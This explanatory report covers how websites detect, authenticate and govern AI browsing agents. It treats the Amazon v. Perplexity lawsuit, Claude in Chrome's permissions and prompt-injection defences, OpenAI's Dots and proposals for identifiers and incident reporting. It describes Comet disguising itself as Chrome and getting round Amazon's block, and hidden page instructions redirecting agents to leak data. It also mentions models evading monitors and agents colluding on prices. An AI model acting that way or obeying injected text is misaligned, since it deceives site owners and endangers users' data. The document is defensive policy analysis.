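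That use raises the more serious objection that a few large companies could end up deciding which agents may use the web. Cloudflare co-wrote the draft, sells bot detection, maintains a list of verified bots and handles about a fifth of the web. If many sites admit only the agents on its list, a new developer will need Cloudflare's approval to reach those sites. In the Perplexity dispute, Cloudflare investigated the company, judged it and imposed the penalty.

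Engineers raised such concerns at the working group's meeting in November 2025. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot that Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, might run to check the prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot had to identify itself, a shop could block it or show it better prices. Gillmor also argued that if bots and detectors kept trying to outwit each other anyway, the scheme's main effect would be a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Mark Nottingham saw good properties in the approach but also a risk of centralisation, because reputations take time to build, which favours established bots. The chairs dropped their planned discussion of detailed proposals, and one acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the group's charter.

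Supporters can reply that signing is cheaper than the alternatives. A small developer can publish a key on an ordinary domain without buying a block of addresses or asking anyone's permission. Free signing software is available in several programming languages, and website owners can check signatures with add-ons for common web servers. SeatGeek runs its own check, so a site doesn't have to depend on Cloudflare's. *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth* (Singh, 2026) proposes directories that a hosting service would run for agents. These answers address the cost of signing, but not the difficulty of persuading thousands of websites to trust an unknown name.

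A *DRAFT Charter* for the working group stated that the design should not create new "choke points" around the identity of bots. Under the approved charter, which is milder, the group should take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks" and address the effects on the web's openness in a later document.

### Signing without a name

*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a way for websites to limit bots without identifying them. The method uses much the same technology as the Private Access Control Tokens that Cloudflare and Mozilla are developing for people. A bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that the bot meets a published policy and gives it a signed endorsement. The policy might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100.

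The bot then proves to a website that it holds an endorsement, without revealing the endorsement itself. The proof includes a code that depends on the endorsement, the website and the current period. If the bot tries to register twice on the same site in one period, the code is the same and the site can detect the repeat, but the bot's codes on different sites don't match. After receiving the proof, the site issues the bot a credential with a request limit, as it would for a person.

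A shop using this system could limit the Consumer Reports bot's request rate but could not tell it apart from other bots with the same anchor, or identify which of them was misbehaving. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that the system doesn't support lists of banned bots or audits of a bot's behaviour, and that it makes patterns such as password testing harder to detect. A bot that can easily obtain several endorsements can also get around the limits.

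The proposal also doesn't remove the gatekeepers. Bots need a small number of widely accepted anchors, and Rescorla and Barnes expect that a large company serving many websites might run its own. Such an anchor could refuse to endorse a bot, but it couldn't later block that bot on just one customer's site. The working group's July 2026 agenda gave this proposal and the signing draft 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

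### Why signing and detection need each other

An agent's operator has little reason to sign its requests if unsigned agents can enter just as easily. Rescorla and Barnes describe how detection gives operators a reason to sign. A site looks for visitors that behave like bots, for example by making many requests in quick succession, and restricts them unless they identify themselves, which an agent can do by signing.

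Signing can also help test detectors, because a valid signature from ChatGPT agent confirms that the visitor is an agent. If a site's behavioural detector flags 900 of 1,000 visits signed this way, its recall for that agent is about 90%. The site could also use the visits as training data, but it would learn little about agents that hide, which may behave differently. It also could not measure false positives, because, as Meunier and Major note, a missing signature does not show that a visitor is human.

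If more agents signed their requests, a detector for the unsigned ones would be wrong about a larger share of the visitors it flagged. In the earlier example, a shop had a million visitors, 0.2% of them agents, and a detector with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% had a precision of 66%. If half the agents signed and the shop ran the detector only on unsigned visitors, it would correctly flag 990 agents and wrongly flag 998 other visitors, so its precision would fall to about 50%.

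Sites also need to monitor agents that sign their requests. A thief with a stolen key produces valid signatures, and so does a genuine agent that a customer is using to test passwords. A shop may notice either one from a sudden rise in failed logins, and can then limit the agent's requests or ask its operator to investigate.

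## Amazon v. Perplexity: what a website may do about an agent it detects

A shop that detects an unwanted agent can try to block it, or it can ask a court to order the agent's developer to keep it off the site. Amazon tried both against Perplexity, whose Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled that Amazon was unlikely to win under anti-hacking law, so websites now depend more on their own ability to recognise agents.

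### From a request to a lawsuit

The dispute began before Comet existed. In November 2024, Perplexity was buying goods for its customers through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. After Amazon objected, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep AI agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, according to Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), in *Demand to Cease and Desist*.

In early August 2025, Amazon found Comet's assistant operating in its store. Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant openly, as Amazon's conditions of use require, and Perplexity refused. Amazon then blocked the assistant, but Kaba says that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got around the block. He doesn't explain how Amazon recognised the assistant, though it could have done so from the assistant's behaviour, as in the FP-Agent experiment.

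On 31 October, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop disguising the assistant and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Amazon sued on 4 November, accusing Perplexity of computer fraud. Perplexity replied in a blog post, *Bullying is Not Innovation* (2025), that a user's assistant "must be indistinguishable from you" and visits websites with the user's permissions and rights.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity's agents from protected areas of the store, according to Law360's *Judge Enjoins Perplexity AI From Accessing Protected Areas Of Amazon.com* (2026). She considered the question close but thought Amazon was likely to win, because the assistant had permission from customers, but not from Amazon, to enter the customers' accounts. The appeals court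 put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

On 4 August, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling "degraded website owners’ ability to set the terms" on which AI agents may enter (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit returned to the trial court.

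### What reaches Amazon when Comet shops

The appeals court relied on a description of Comet from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital rights group that filed a brief supporting Perplexity together with Mozilla and others. Comet has three parts: a browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers. If a user asks for a kettle, they work together as follows:

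1. The browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. If the user has logged in, the browser also sends the cookie by which Amazon recognises the account.
2. The assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers work out the next step and return an instruction, such as pressing "add to basket".
4. The assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, which sends the resulting request to Amazon.

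Perplexity's servers direct the shopping but never connect to Amazon's. Amazon receives requests from the customer's own computer and account. The Electronic Frontier Foundation says the customer's password also stays on that computer. But if the assistant opens a page of past orders, a screenshot of the page can carry those orders to Perplexity.

### Why the court said the user has access

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law of 1986, allows a company to sue anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information from it and causes at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Kaba argued that the cost of tracing and blocking Comet counted as loss. The trial court found that Amazon had met the threshold, according to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), and the appeal depended on the meaning of "accesses".

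In an earlier case, the Supreme Court had defined access as entering a computer system or a part of one. According to the law firm WSGR, the appeals judges applied this definition by first asking whether Perplexity communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and found that it did not. They then asked whether Perplexity used the assistant to get in, and decided that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or a company, and the judges held that the assistant is only a tool.

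Even if the assistant is a tool, it may be unclear whether the user or Perplexity is using it to enter Amazon's site. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters, according to a report carried by Stockopedia. Amazon also argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive because they told the assistant what to do. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions is not the same as entering Amazon's servers. That gives courts a clear technical test, but one that has little to do with the effect on Amazon's shop. The same model could send the same instructions to a browser in Perplexity's cloud instead of one on the user's computer, and Amazon would receive much the same orders.

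The judges were cautious partly because the Act is also a criminal law, and courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity had broken into Amazon's computers, the customers who let it in might have committed a crime by helping.

Amazon's best precedent was a 2016 case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, a company that collected people's social media updates in one place. Power had its users' permission but kept going after Facebook told it to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that the judges considered Amazon's case different because Power's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook without going through a user's machine first. In another case, a court had found that a browser extension's passive collection of data Meta had already sent to the user was not access. Comet falls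 between the two because it acts on the page, but through the user's computer.

Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason. That law defines access more broadly and covers causing input to a computer, which Perplexity's instructions could arguably do. But the judges held that the user was still the person accessing the computer or causing the access.

### Why the ruling may push agents onto users' computers

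The judges decided only what "access" means in the two laws, as applied to Comet's use of Amazon, and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They also assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win on the evidence so far, so further evidence could change the outcome. Under Cooley's reading of the opinion, the result could differ if a developer has more control over its agent or if the developer's servers contact the website directly.

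Many agents already work that way. ChatGPT agent, for example, browses from OpenAI's cloud, so OpenAI's own machines connect to the shop. A website would probably have a stronger anti-hacking claim against such an agent than against Comet, but it would still have to show that the access was unauthorised.

This gives developers a legal reason to move agents onto users' computers, and WSGR advises them to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools visit. But local agents are the hardest to recognise from connection data. If developers follow the advice, websites will have to rely more on behavioural telemetry, which intrudes more on users' privacy.

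### Amazon's case for disclosure

Amazon argues that a business that buys things for customers should operate openly and respect a shop's decision about whether to take part. It compares Comet to food delivery apps, which work this way with restaurants. An agent that identifies itself lets the shop monitor it, restrict harmful conduct and raise problems with its developer. Disclosure would also place little burden on Perplexity. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity had declined to use a User-Agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant.

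Amazon's security argument has some support. Kaba cites reports from 2025 that a single malicious link could make Comet steal a user's data, and that Comet visited a phishing site and asked its user for bank details without warning them. A shop may also have to sort out the orders that a hijacked agent places. The appeals court nevertheless found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing as grounds for an injunction.

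Amazon also says Comet makes shopping worse. For example, it says Comet may miss the best price and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The court called this evidence weak and abstract. Customers who dislike the results can also stop using Comet, so a worse shopping experience is a poor reason for Amazon to make that choice for them.

Advertising gives websites a more direct interest in knowing who is visiting. Amazon, for instance, has to avoid billing advertisers for ads that agents view. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents more than 2,200 US publishers, supported Amazon partly because publishers need to show advertisers that they reach people. But this interest justifies only identifying agents, not excluding them. If Comet identified itself, Amazon could avoid charging advertisers for its ad views and still accept its orders.

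### The case for choosing one's own tool

A website does not normally decide which browser its visitors use. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that if Amazon could forbid Comet under anti-hacking law, other sites could forbid password managers and screen readers. In 2020, Facebook threatened to use such laws against the developers of a small alternative browser because the browser changed how Facebook looked to people using it.

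Disclosure can also defeat the purpose of a visit, as in the earlier example of a bot that checks the prices an anonymous shopper would see. Journalists at ProPublica used a program that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer and found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers. A shop could also show worse offers to a customer's agent if the agent identified itself.

The comparison with a screen reader is imperfect because a screen reader presents a page to its user, while Comet can send the page to another company whose model chooses what to press. The brief also argues that most of Amazon's pages are public, but the injunction covered only the protected areas, where customers manage their accounts and pay.

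The right to use an assistant also doesn't automatically include a right to conceal it. A user could choose Comet and still let Amazon know that it was acting for them. Perplexity had a practical reason not to disclose the assistant, since Amazon had repeatedly asked it to remove Amazon from Comet and would probably have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself. It is easier to demand disclosure from developers when a website commits to admitting agents that behave well.

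### What a website can still do

The ruling doesn't require Amazon to allow Comet on its site. Amazon can continue to block the assistant, limit its requests or ask for a confirmation code at checkout. It can also suspend the accounts of customers who break its rules, though this would punish customers for their choice of software without penalizing the developer.

The judges added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Such terms can be effective in court. hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, won an important ruling under the anti-hacking law in an earlier case, but Ropes & Gray note that it later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a judgment for $500,000 and a permanent ban. However, hiQ had itself broken the user agreement by scraping and using fake profiles. When a customer shops on Amazon through Comet,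 the most obvious party to Amazon's terms is that customer, and few shops will want to sue their customers.

In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman says that if only the user has access, the user may also bear the legal risk. People could break a contract without realising it unless they checked every site's rules before using an assistant. But Goldman also says that Amazon stated its wishes clearly and might reasonably expect the law to support them.

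A website can also bring other claims against the developer. WSGR lists trespass to chattels (interference with property such as a server), interference with business relationships, and possibly violation of the copyright law against bypassing technical protections. Goldman cites a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG on several legal theories. The facts are unclear, but as he reads them, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and helped relay their requests through many addresses. A developer may therefore be liable for software that its customers run.

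### More work for the detector

An injunction would have spared Amazon much of the work of detecting Comet's assistant, because Perplexity would have had to change Comet to keep every copy out of the protected areas. Without one, Amazon has to recognise the assistant on each visit and adapt whenever Perplexity changes it.

Contract claims also require evidence that a particular customer used an agent. Agents are so rare that a single flag, even from a good detector, is too unreliable to serve as that evidence. Amazon could build a better case from repeated visits, but it would have to keep behavioural records on its customers for longer.

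### When the shop sells its own assistant

Amazon has its own AI shopping tools. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Rufus answers questions about products on Amazon but doesn't compare them with other shops' products. Futurism reports that Buy for Me makes purchases for the user and can also search for branded items sold elsewhere. Perplexity told the appeals court that Amazon wanted to stifle competition so that it could promote such tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon disputes that advertising was its motive.

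Amazon does have a financial incentive to block Comet. SiliconANGLE (2025) points out that Amazon's Help Me Decide tool keeps shoppers looking at the site, where targeted ads can influence them, while Comet takes them almost completely out of the shopping process. Comet can also send a buyer to a cheaper shop.

Blocking comparison tools can be expensive for consumers. The Electronic Frontier Foundation cites an estimate that airlines' efforts to undermine fare comparison cost US travellers $7.3 billion a year. The effect depends on the size of the company doing the blocking. Losing access to Amazon limits a comparison agent much more than losing access to one small kettle shop. Amazon has over 300 million customers, according to *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers* (Yona, 2026).

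Better detection makes this problem more serious, because a shop that can tell Comet from other agents can block a rival and admit a partner. The block looks the same whether the shop's reason is security or competition. A regulator could learn more by checking, for example, whether the shop publishes its security requirements and request limits, and whether it admits every outside agent that meets them. On this basis, a shop can more easily defend requiring agents to identify themselves than banning agents that already do so.

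The appeals court did not have to decide whether Amazon had broken competition law. It considered competition only indirectly, when it concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" and hold back a new technology. Amazon can check its own assistant's instructions and actions directly, but it has to infer what Comet is doing from traces in a customer's browser. A future competition case would have to consider this difference, which may make some extra checks on outside agents reasonable.

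## Claude for Chrome: controls on the agent's side and how they divide the work with websites

An agent's developer receives the user's instruction, so it doesn't have to infer what the agent is doing from clicks and typing. It can also stop an action before any website receives it. Claude for Chrome, which Anthropic now calls Claude in Chrome, is a useful example because Anthropic documents its controls in some detail. Anthropic launched the extension as a pilot in August 2025 and opened it to all paying customers a year later.

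### What the user can permit

Users choose between three modes, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. In manual mode, Claude asks before it acts. In automatic mode, it keeps working while a safety check reviews each action and blocks any that look unsafe. If the check keeps blocking actions, Claude goes back to asking about every step. In the third mode, Claude doesn't stop to ask and no automatic check runs. Automatic mode is the default in the newer version of the extension's side panel, so many users no longer approve each step.

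Users can give permission for a single action or for everything on a particular website, and can withdraw it later. Even with standing permission for a website, Claude asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters information that may be sensitive.

Anthropic bars Claude from some actions altogether, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* adds that Claude cannot open adult sites or known piracy sites. The pilot also blocked financial sites (SiliconANGLE, 2025), but Claude now asks for permission before opening them. Anthropic also forbids Claude to bypass CAPTCHAs, which is consistent with Claude's refusals in the experiment by Fayolle and colleagues. The ban on purchases may not prevent all of them, since the safety page lists purchases among the actions for which users remain responsible.

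When a company gives Claude to its staff, its administrators can also turn the extension off for everyone, restrict it to a list of approved websites or block particular ones.

### Defences against hidden instructions

Anthropic considers the biggest risk for browsing agents to be prompt injection, in which hidden text on a page redirects the agent. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes several layers of defence. The company trains its models on a growing library of attacks. Detectors called probes scan each page or email that Claude opens and warn the model if the content looks like an attack. A classifier then compares the action Claude is about to take with the user's original request and blocks the action if the two don't match.

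A website cannot make this last comparison. If a user asks Claude to draft replies to some emails and a hidden instruction tells it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the classifier has good reason to block the forwarding. The email service, however, receives only a valid request from the user's account.

Anthropic's latest test uses attacks from professional red-teamers, security testers who act as attackers. Of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, 17.6% succeeded, and the strongest safeguards of the time reduced this only to 16.7%. Without added safeguards, 3.8% succeeded against Opus 5, and none did with the current probes and classifier. Most of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 therefore came from the model itself. With the current safeguards, no attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all of which Anthropic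 rates as low severity.

The early pilot did much worse, although in a different set of tests. In autonomous mode, 23.6% of attacks succeeded without safeguards and 11.2% succeeded with them, which Willison (2025) called "a catastrophic failure rate".

A score of zero doesn't prove that attacks cannot succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack worked on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if each scenario were an independent trial, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3% by the rule of three. Attackers can also keep trying. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate against Opus 5 was 2.0% after 15 attempts.

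Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for how often the classifier blocks harmless actions. The tests covered only hostile instructions, so they don't show how often Claude makes ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong date.

### What Anthropic and its customers can record

Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in, and these become part of the conversation. In automatic mode, Anthropic can also keep a copy of the latest screenshot with its record of the safety check. Users can look up the permissions they have given and, in the newer side panel, reopen past sessions.

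Customers on the Enterprise plan can get much fuller records. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes transcripts that contain the user's prompts, Claude's responses and tool use, a verified user ID and the time of each message. The feature is still in beta. The newer side panel runs as a session of Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, so the transcripts should include browsing.

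A company can also send activity events to its own monitoring system, but Anthropic exports nothing until an administrator sets this up. *Securing Claude Cowork*, a guide from the security vendor Harmonic Security, advises companies to enable the Compliance API before they give Cowork to staff. The API's activity feed does not cover events from before it was enabled, so a company that enables it only after an incident may find no record of what happened.

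### How OpenAI's agents differ

Claude in Chrome works in the user's browser with their logins, while OpenAI gives each of its Dots a separate computer. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules that users can set and a separate check before a Dot acts. When an agent requests an action in a connected app, the user can approve only that action or include future low-risk actions. OpenAI also offers a standing approval for some personal accounts.

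OpenAI also restricts which links an agent may open on its own, since an attacker can use a made-up web address to carry stolen data. The agent can load an address automatically if an independent crawler has already found it on the public web. Otherwise, OpenAI has the agent try another website or shows the user a warning.

The biggest difference is that Dots can buy things. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a payment system that hides the user's card details from the agent and requires a security check for every purchase. Steele's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026) reports that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time. It also asks websites to make sure they don't block agents by accident, so even a well-controlled purchase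 depends on how the shop's detector treats the agent.

### A ticket for the wrong day

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a train ticket to Boston for Friday evening and spend no more than $80. The Friday trains cost $95. The agent buys a $74 ticket for Saturday, which is within the limit but useless to the user.

Claude in Chrome should stop before payment and leave the purchase to the user. A Dot could complete the purchase once the user approved it. But the user might see that the total is under $80 and touch the fingerprint sensor without reading the date.

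| | What they see | When they could stop the purchase | What they could prove afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The instruction, the approval screen and, if they watch, the agent's steps | While the agent is working, or at the approval screen | The price they paid and, if they kept the conversation, what they asked for |
| Agent's developer | The instruction, the pages the agent opened and every action it took | Before any action, by blocking it or asking the user | If it kept logs, the instruction and each step that followed |
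| Website | The search, clicks, form and payment, and often the customer's account, but not the instruction | Before accepting the order, by asking the customer to confirm; before departure, by cancelling the ticket | Which tickets it offered, what the order contained and when it arrived |

This order looks ordinary to the ticket seller because many customers travel on Saturdays. With a perfect detector, the seller would learn only that an agent had placed it. The seller could check the order against the user's limits only if the user's side sent those limits, as Google's Agent Payments Protocol allows.

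A simple spending limit wouldn't have helped either, because an $80 cap lets a $74 ticket through. To catch the mistake, someone has to compare the order with the whole instruction, and normally only the user and the developer can do that. Anthropic's classifier makes this kind of comparison, but the company has not published results for mistakes like this one.

Finding the cause would take records from both sides. If the agent's last screenshot shows Friday selected and the seller received an order for Saturday, the seller's form is probably at fault. If the screenshot shows Saturday, the agent probably chose it. If the page also contained hidden text telling agents to pick the cheapest day, somebody may have attacked the agent. The seller's order record would look the same in all these cases.

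Either company might have to pay for the ticket, so both would have an interest in the outcome. Two independent logs that agree are therefore much better evidence than one.

### What only the website can notice

Suppose 300 agents from five developers buy Saturday tickets in one week, and most of their users ask for refunds. Each developer may receive a few dozen complaints among thousands about other websites. The seller receives all the refund requests and can work out that its date picker confuses agents.

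*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the same division of knowledge between an agent's operator and a flight-booking website. It also notes that some problems appear only across many agents. One agent moving money or data quickly may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a service. Agents from different developers could also collude to raise prices, and no single developer's records would show it.

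When one agent works across many websites, its developer can see more of its activity than any single website can. If a user has an agent try a stolen card at 40 shops, each shop records one failed payment, but the developer can find all 40 attempts in a single session.

The seller could notice a faulty date picker without identifying every agent, by comparing refund rates between visitors its detector flags and everyone else. False flags would make the difference look smaller, but a large problem should still be visible.

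### Where the agent's own controls fail

Approval prompts work only if people read them. SiliconANGLE raised the problem of automation bias when the Claude pilot began. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warns that people may ignore warnings that are too frequent or complicated, much as they skip terms of service. Someone who has approved 40 harmless steps is likely to approve the next one too. Anthropic's automatic mode removes most of the prompts, which may help users pay attention to the rest, but they then have to trust the developer's classifier with the actions that no longer prompt them.

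Developers may also leave out some controls for commercial reasons. Chan and colleagues suggest that an AI company could hesitate to let users limit activities that earn it money, such as making purchases or viewing ads.

Many developers publish little about their controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers. It found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety.

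| What the Index looked for | Result among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| A documented way to pause or stop the agent | Found for 20; missing for 4 that act autonomously |
| Tools for users to monitor usage | 12 had none, or only notices about usage limits |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions and reasoning | Available for 10 |
| Telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI | No documented practice for 21 |
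| Stable User-Agent names and address ranges that a website can check | Published for 7 |
| Browser names and connections that resemble an ordinary person's | Explicitly used by 6 |

Browser agents gave users particularly few chances to step in. With Comet and Browser Use, for example, once users sent a request, they could not easily intervene until the agent finished.

A developer may have a control that it hasn't publicly documented. The developers had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of them gave substantive comments. The Index also predates Dots and the general release of Claude in Chrome, so some of its findings may be out of date. Still, a website deciding whether to trust an unfamiliar agent can usually rely only on the developer's public documents.

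Some agents have no company operating them. Anyone can run Browser Use on their own computer with a downloadable model, remove any approval prompts and keep no logs. Nobody else then has the user's instruction, and no developer can stop the agent remotely. The website's records may be the only ones an investigator can get. Claude in Chrome is different because Anthropic's servers run the model, even though the agent works in the user's browser.

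People may also learn less from those records as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that recent models more often escaped detection by a monitor that could see only their actions.

### Identifiers and activity logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues propose three ways to keep track of agents: identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier is attached to an agent's requests so that the recipient can tell that an agent is involved, or which one. It can also link to an "agent card", which might list the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people or companies responsible for it. The designer can limit who sees which details.

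In one example, people complain to a regulator about an agent that runs financial scams. The regulator matches the identifier in the transactions to the agent's card, then asks the company that runs the agent to investigate it or shut it down.

A signed request under Web Bot Auth provides part of this, because the signature links the request to an operator's web address, but thousands of users may share that signature. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish between copies of the same agent, and logs of each action, intermediate result and handover between agents. With both measures, the ticket seller could give the developer an identifier from the Saturday order, and the developer could find the exact session.

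Software should be easier to log well than human activity. Kolt points out in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that developers can design agents to record their own activity automatically, whereas a human travel agent has to write things down. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest varying the detail with the risk. A developer might keep only a summary when an agent compares kettles but record every step when it trades shares.

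They also give websites and other services a role in enforcement. A bank could admit only agents with identifiers from developers it trusts, which would give other developers a reason to adopt identifiers. The bank would probably offer such agents a dedicated interface that is faster and more reliable than clicking through pages.

Chan, Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can ignore the dedicated interface and use the normal website as a person would. The bank then has to detect the agent or ask for proof that a human is present before a high-risk action. It also has to enforce its conditions largely by itself, since Amazon's defeat on appeal makes anti-hacking law an unreliable way to stop agents in a user's browser.

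### Incident reports and refunds

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* also proposes a system for reporting incidents. The company that runs an agent may never learn of harm the agent causes elsewhere, so Chan, Wei and colleagues want the people, businesses and other agents that deal with it to be able to report problems. They consider these reports especially useful for agents that run locally, because no intermediary company can monitor them.

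A report on the Saturday ticket could contain just the time, the order number, the agent's identifier if it had one, a copy of the page the seller served and a description of the harm. The developer could match these details to its own log without receiving the seller's records on other customers.

The report would be much less useful without an identifier. Chan, Wei and colleagues doubt that a business dealing with an anonymous agent would have enough information for an investigation. A connection fingerprint might show only that the visitor used Chrome. But if 50 shops reported the same unusual typing pattern in the same week, investigators could at least warn other shops.

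An incident system also has to handle false reports. Agents can write convincing complaints in bulk, and an attacker could use these to distract a regulator from a real incident. Requiring people to prove their identity before filing would help, but it would also discourage some honest reports.

Chan, Wei and colleagues also propose "rollbacks", or ways to undo an agent's actions. For the Saturday ticket, this would mean cancelling the order and refunding the user. Sellers may resist, because demand is hard to predict if customers can cancel whenever their agents make a mistake. Easy refunds could also make users and developers careless, since somebody else would pay. An insurer could cover the refunds and charge the user a fee for each claim, so the user would still have some reason to check the date.

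ChatGPT Wallet keeps the card's protections for eligible disputes. These may not help a user who approved the Saturday ticket with a fingerprint, because the seller delivered what the order specified.

### Who could require websites to report

Websites have little reason to report incidents voluntarily. A report takes staff time, and a seller that admits to hosting hidden instructions may lose customers. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that several civil society groups already collect reports of AI incidents, but that nothing commits governments or companies to respond. They expect that holding anyone accountable will take some government intervention. They also suggest confidential reports, which the aviation industry uses to learn from mistakes without embarrassing the people who admit them.

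Payment networks could act without waiting for a new law. Visa already vets agents under its Trusted Agent Protocol, and it could require participating shops and developers to report disputed purchases. This would cover the train ticket, but not an agent that posts fake reviews or copies a catalogue.

Financial regulators could add incidents involving agents to those that banks must report. Requiring websites in general to report such incidents would need legislation, probably with an exemption for small businesses that have no staff to write the reports. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest concentrating visibility measures on high-risk services and business use, and the same approach would suit incident reports.

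If such a law required websites to report every suspicious visit by an agent, they would have to run detectors on all their visitors, and many of the reports would be about people. In the earlier example with a false positive rate of 1%, about five out of six flagged visitors were not agents. The law could instead apply only after a harm that the site already knows about, such as a disputed payment or a hijacked account. The site's report would then include any evidence that an agent was involved and state how reliable that evidence is.

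A website may also compete with the developer it reports. Amazon sells its own shopping assistant, so it has a commercial reason to report Comet's mistakes more readily than its own. A regulator could require the same reports for both assistants and let the outside developer reply using its own logs.

### The danger of central surveillance

A single database combining the logs of every agent and every website would make investigations easiest, but it would also contain much of what people buy, read and ask for. Chan, Ezell and colleagues warn that if agents take over many human activities, information about agents may amount to information about their users. They add that agents may be easier to monitor than people, because so much of their activity passes through the few companies that run them, and that governments or those companies could abuse this.

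Agent-side controls already create some of this risk. To check whether an action is safe, Anthropic's software may need a screenshot of the page, which can contain a bank balance or a message from a friend. Anthropic advises users to keep Claude away from sensitive sites, and it doesn't let companies have the extension's data deleted immediately. A website has much less information about each user, but its monitoring also covers people who never chose to use an agent.

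Identifiers, like signed requests, raise a worry about gatekeepers, because people might have to use one of a few certified developers, even one that kept excessive logs. Chan, Ezell and colleagues suggest free, open-source tools that would let people add a valid identifier to an agent they run themselves. The tools would be modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free security certificates to websites.

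A less intrusive system would leave each log with the company that made it. When somebody reported an incident, an identifier would link the developer's record to the website's record of that one event. The identifier should be different on each website, so that shops couldn't use it to track customers across the web. Chan, Ezell and colleagues would let investigators see identifiable records only if they showed a compelling need or an independent party approved the request. They point to the US regulator of futures trading, which collects personal information on traders whose positions exceed a certain size.

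The drawback is that some harms never lead to a report. An agent might slightly favour its developer's own products in each purchase, costing every user a dollar or two that nobody notices. Chan, Ezell and colleagues say that finding such slow or scattered effects may require companies to keep logs for a long time and combine them across agents, which is what makes a central database dangerous. In this example, at least, a regulator could start without anyone's name, using totals such as how much each agent spends at each shop and how that shop's prices compare with its rivals'.
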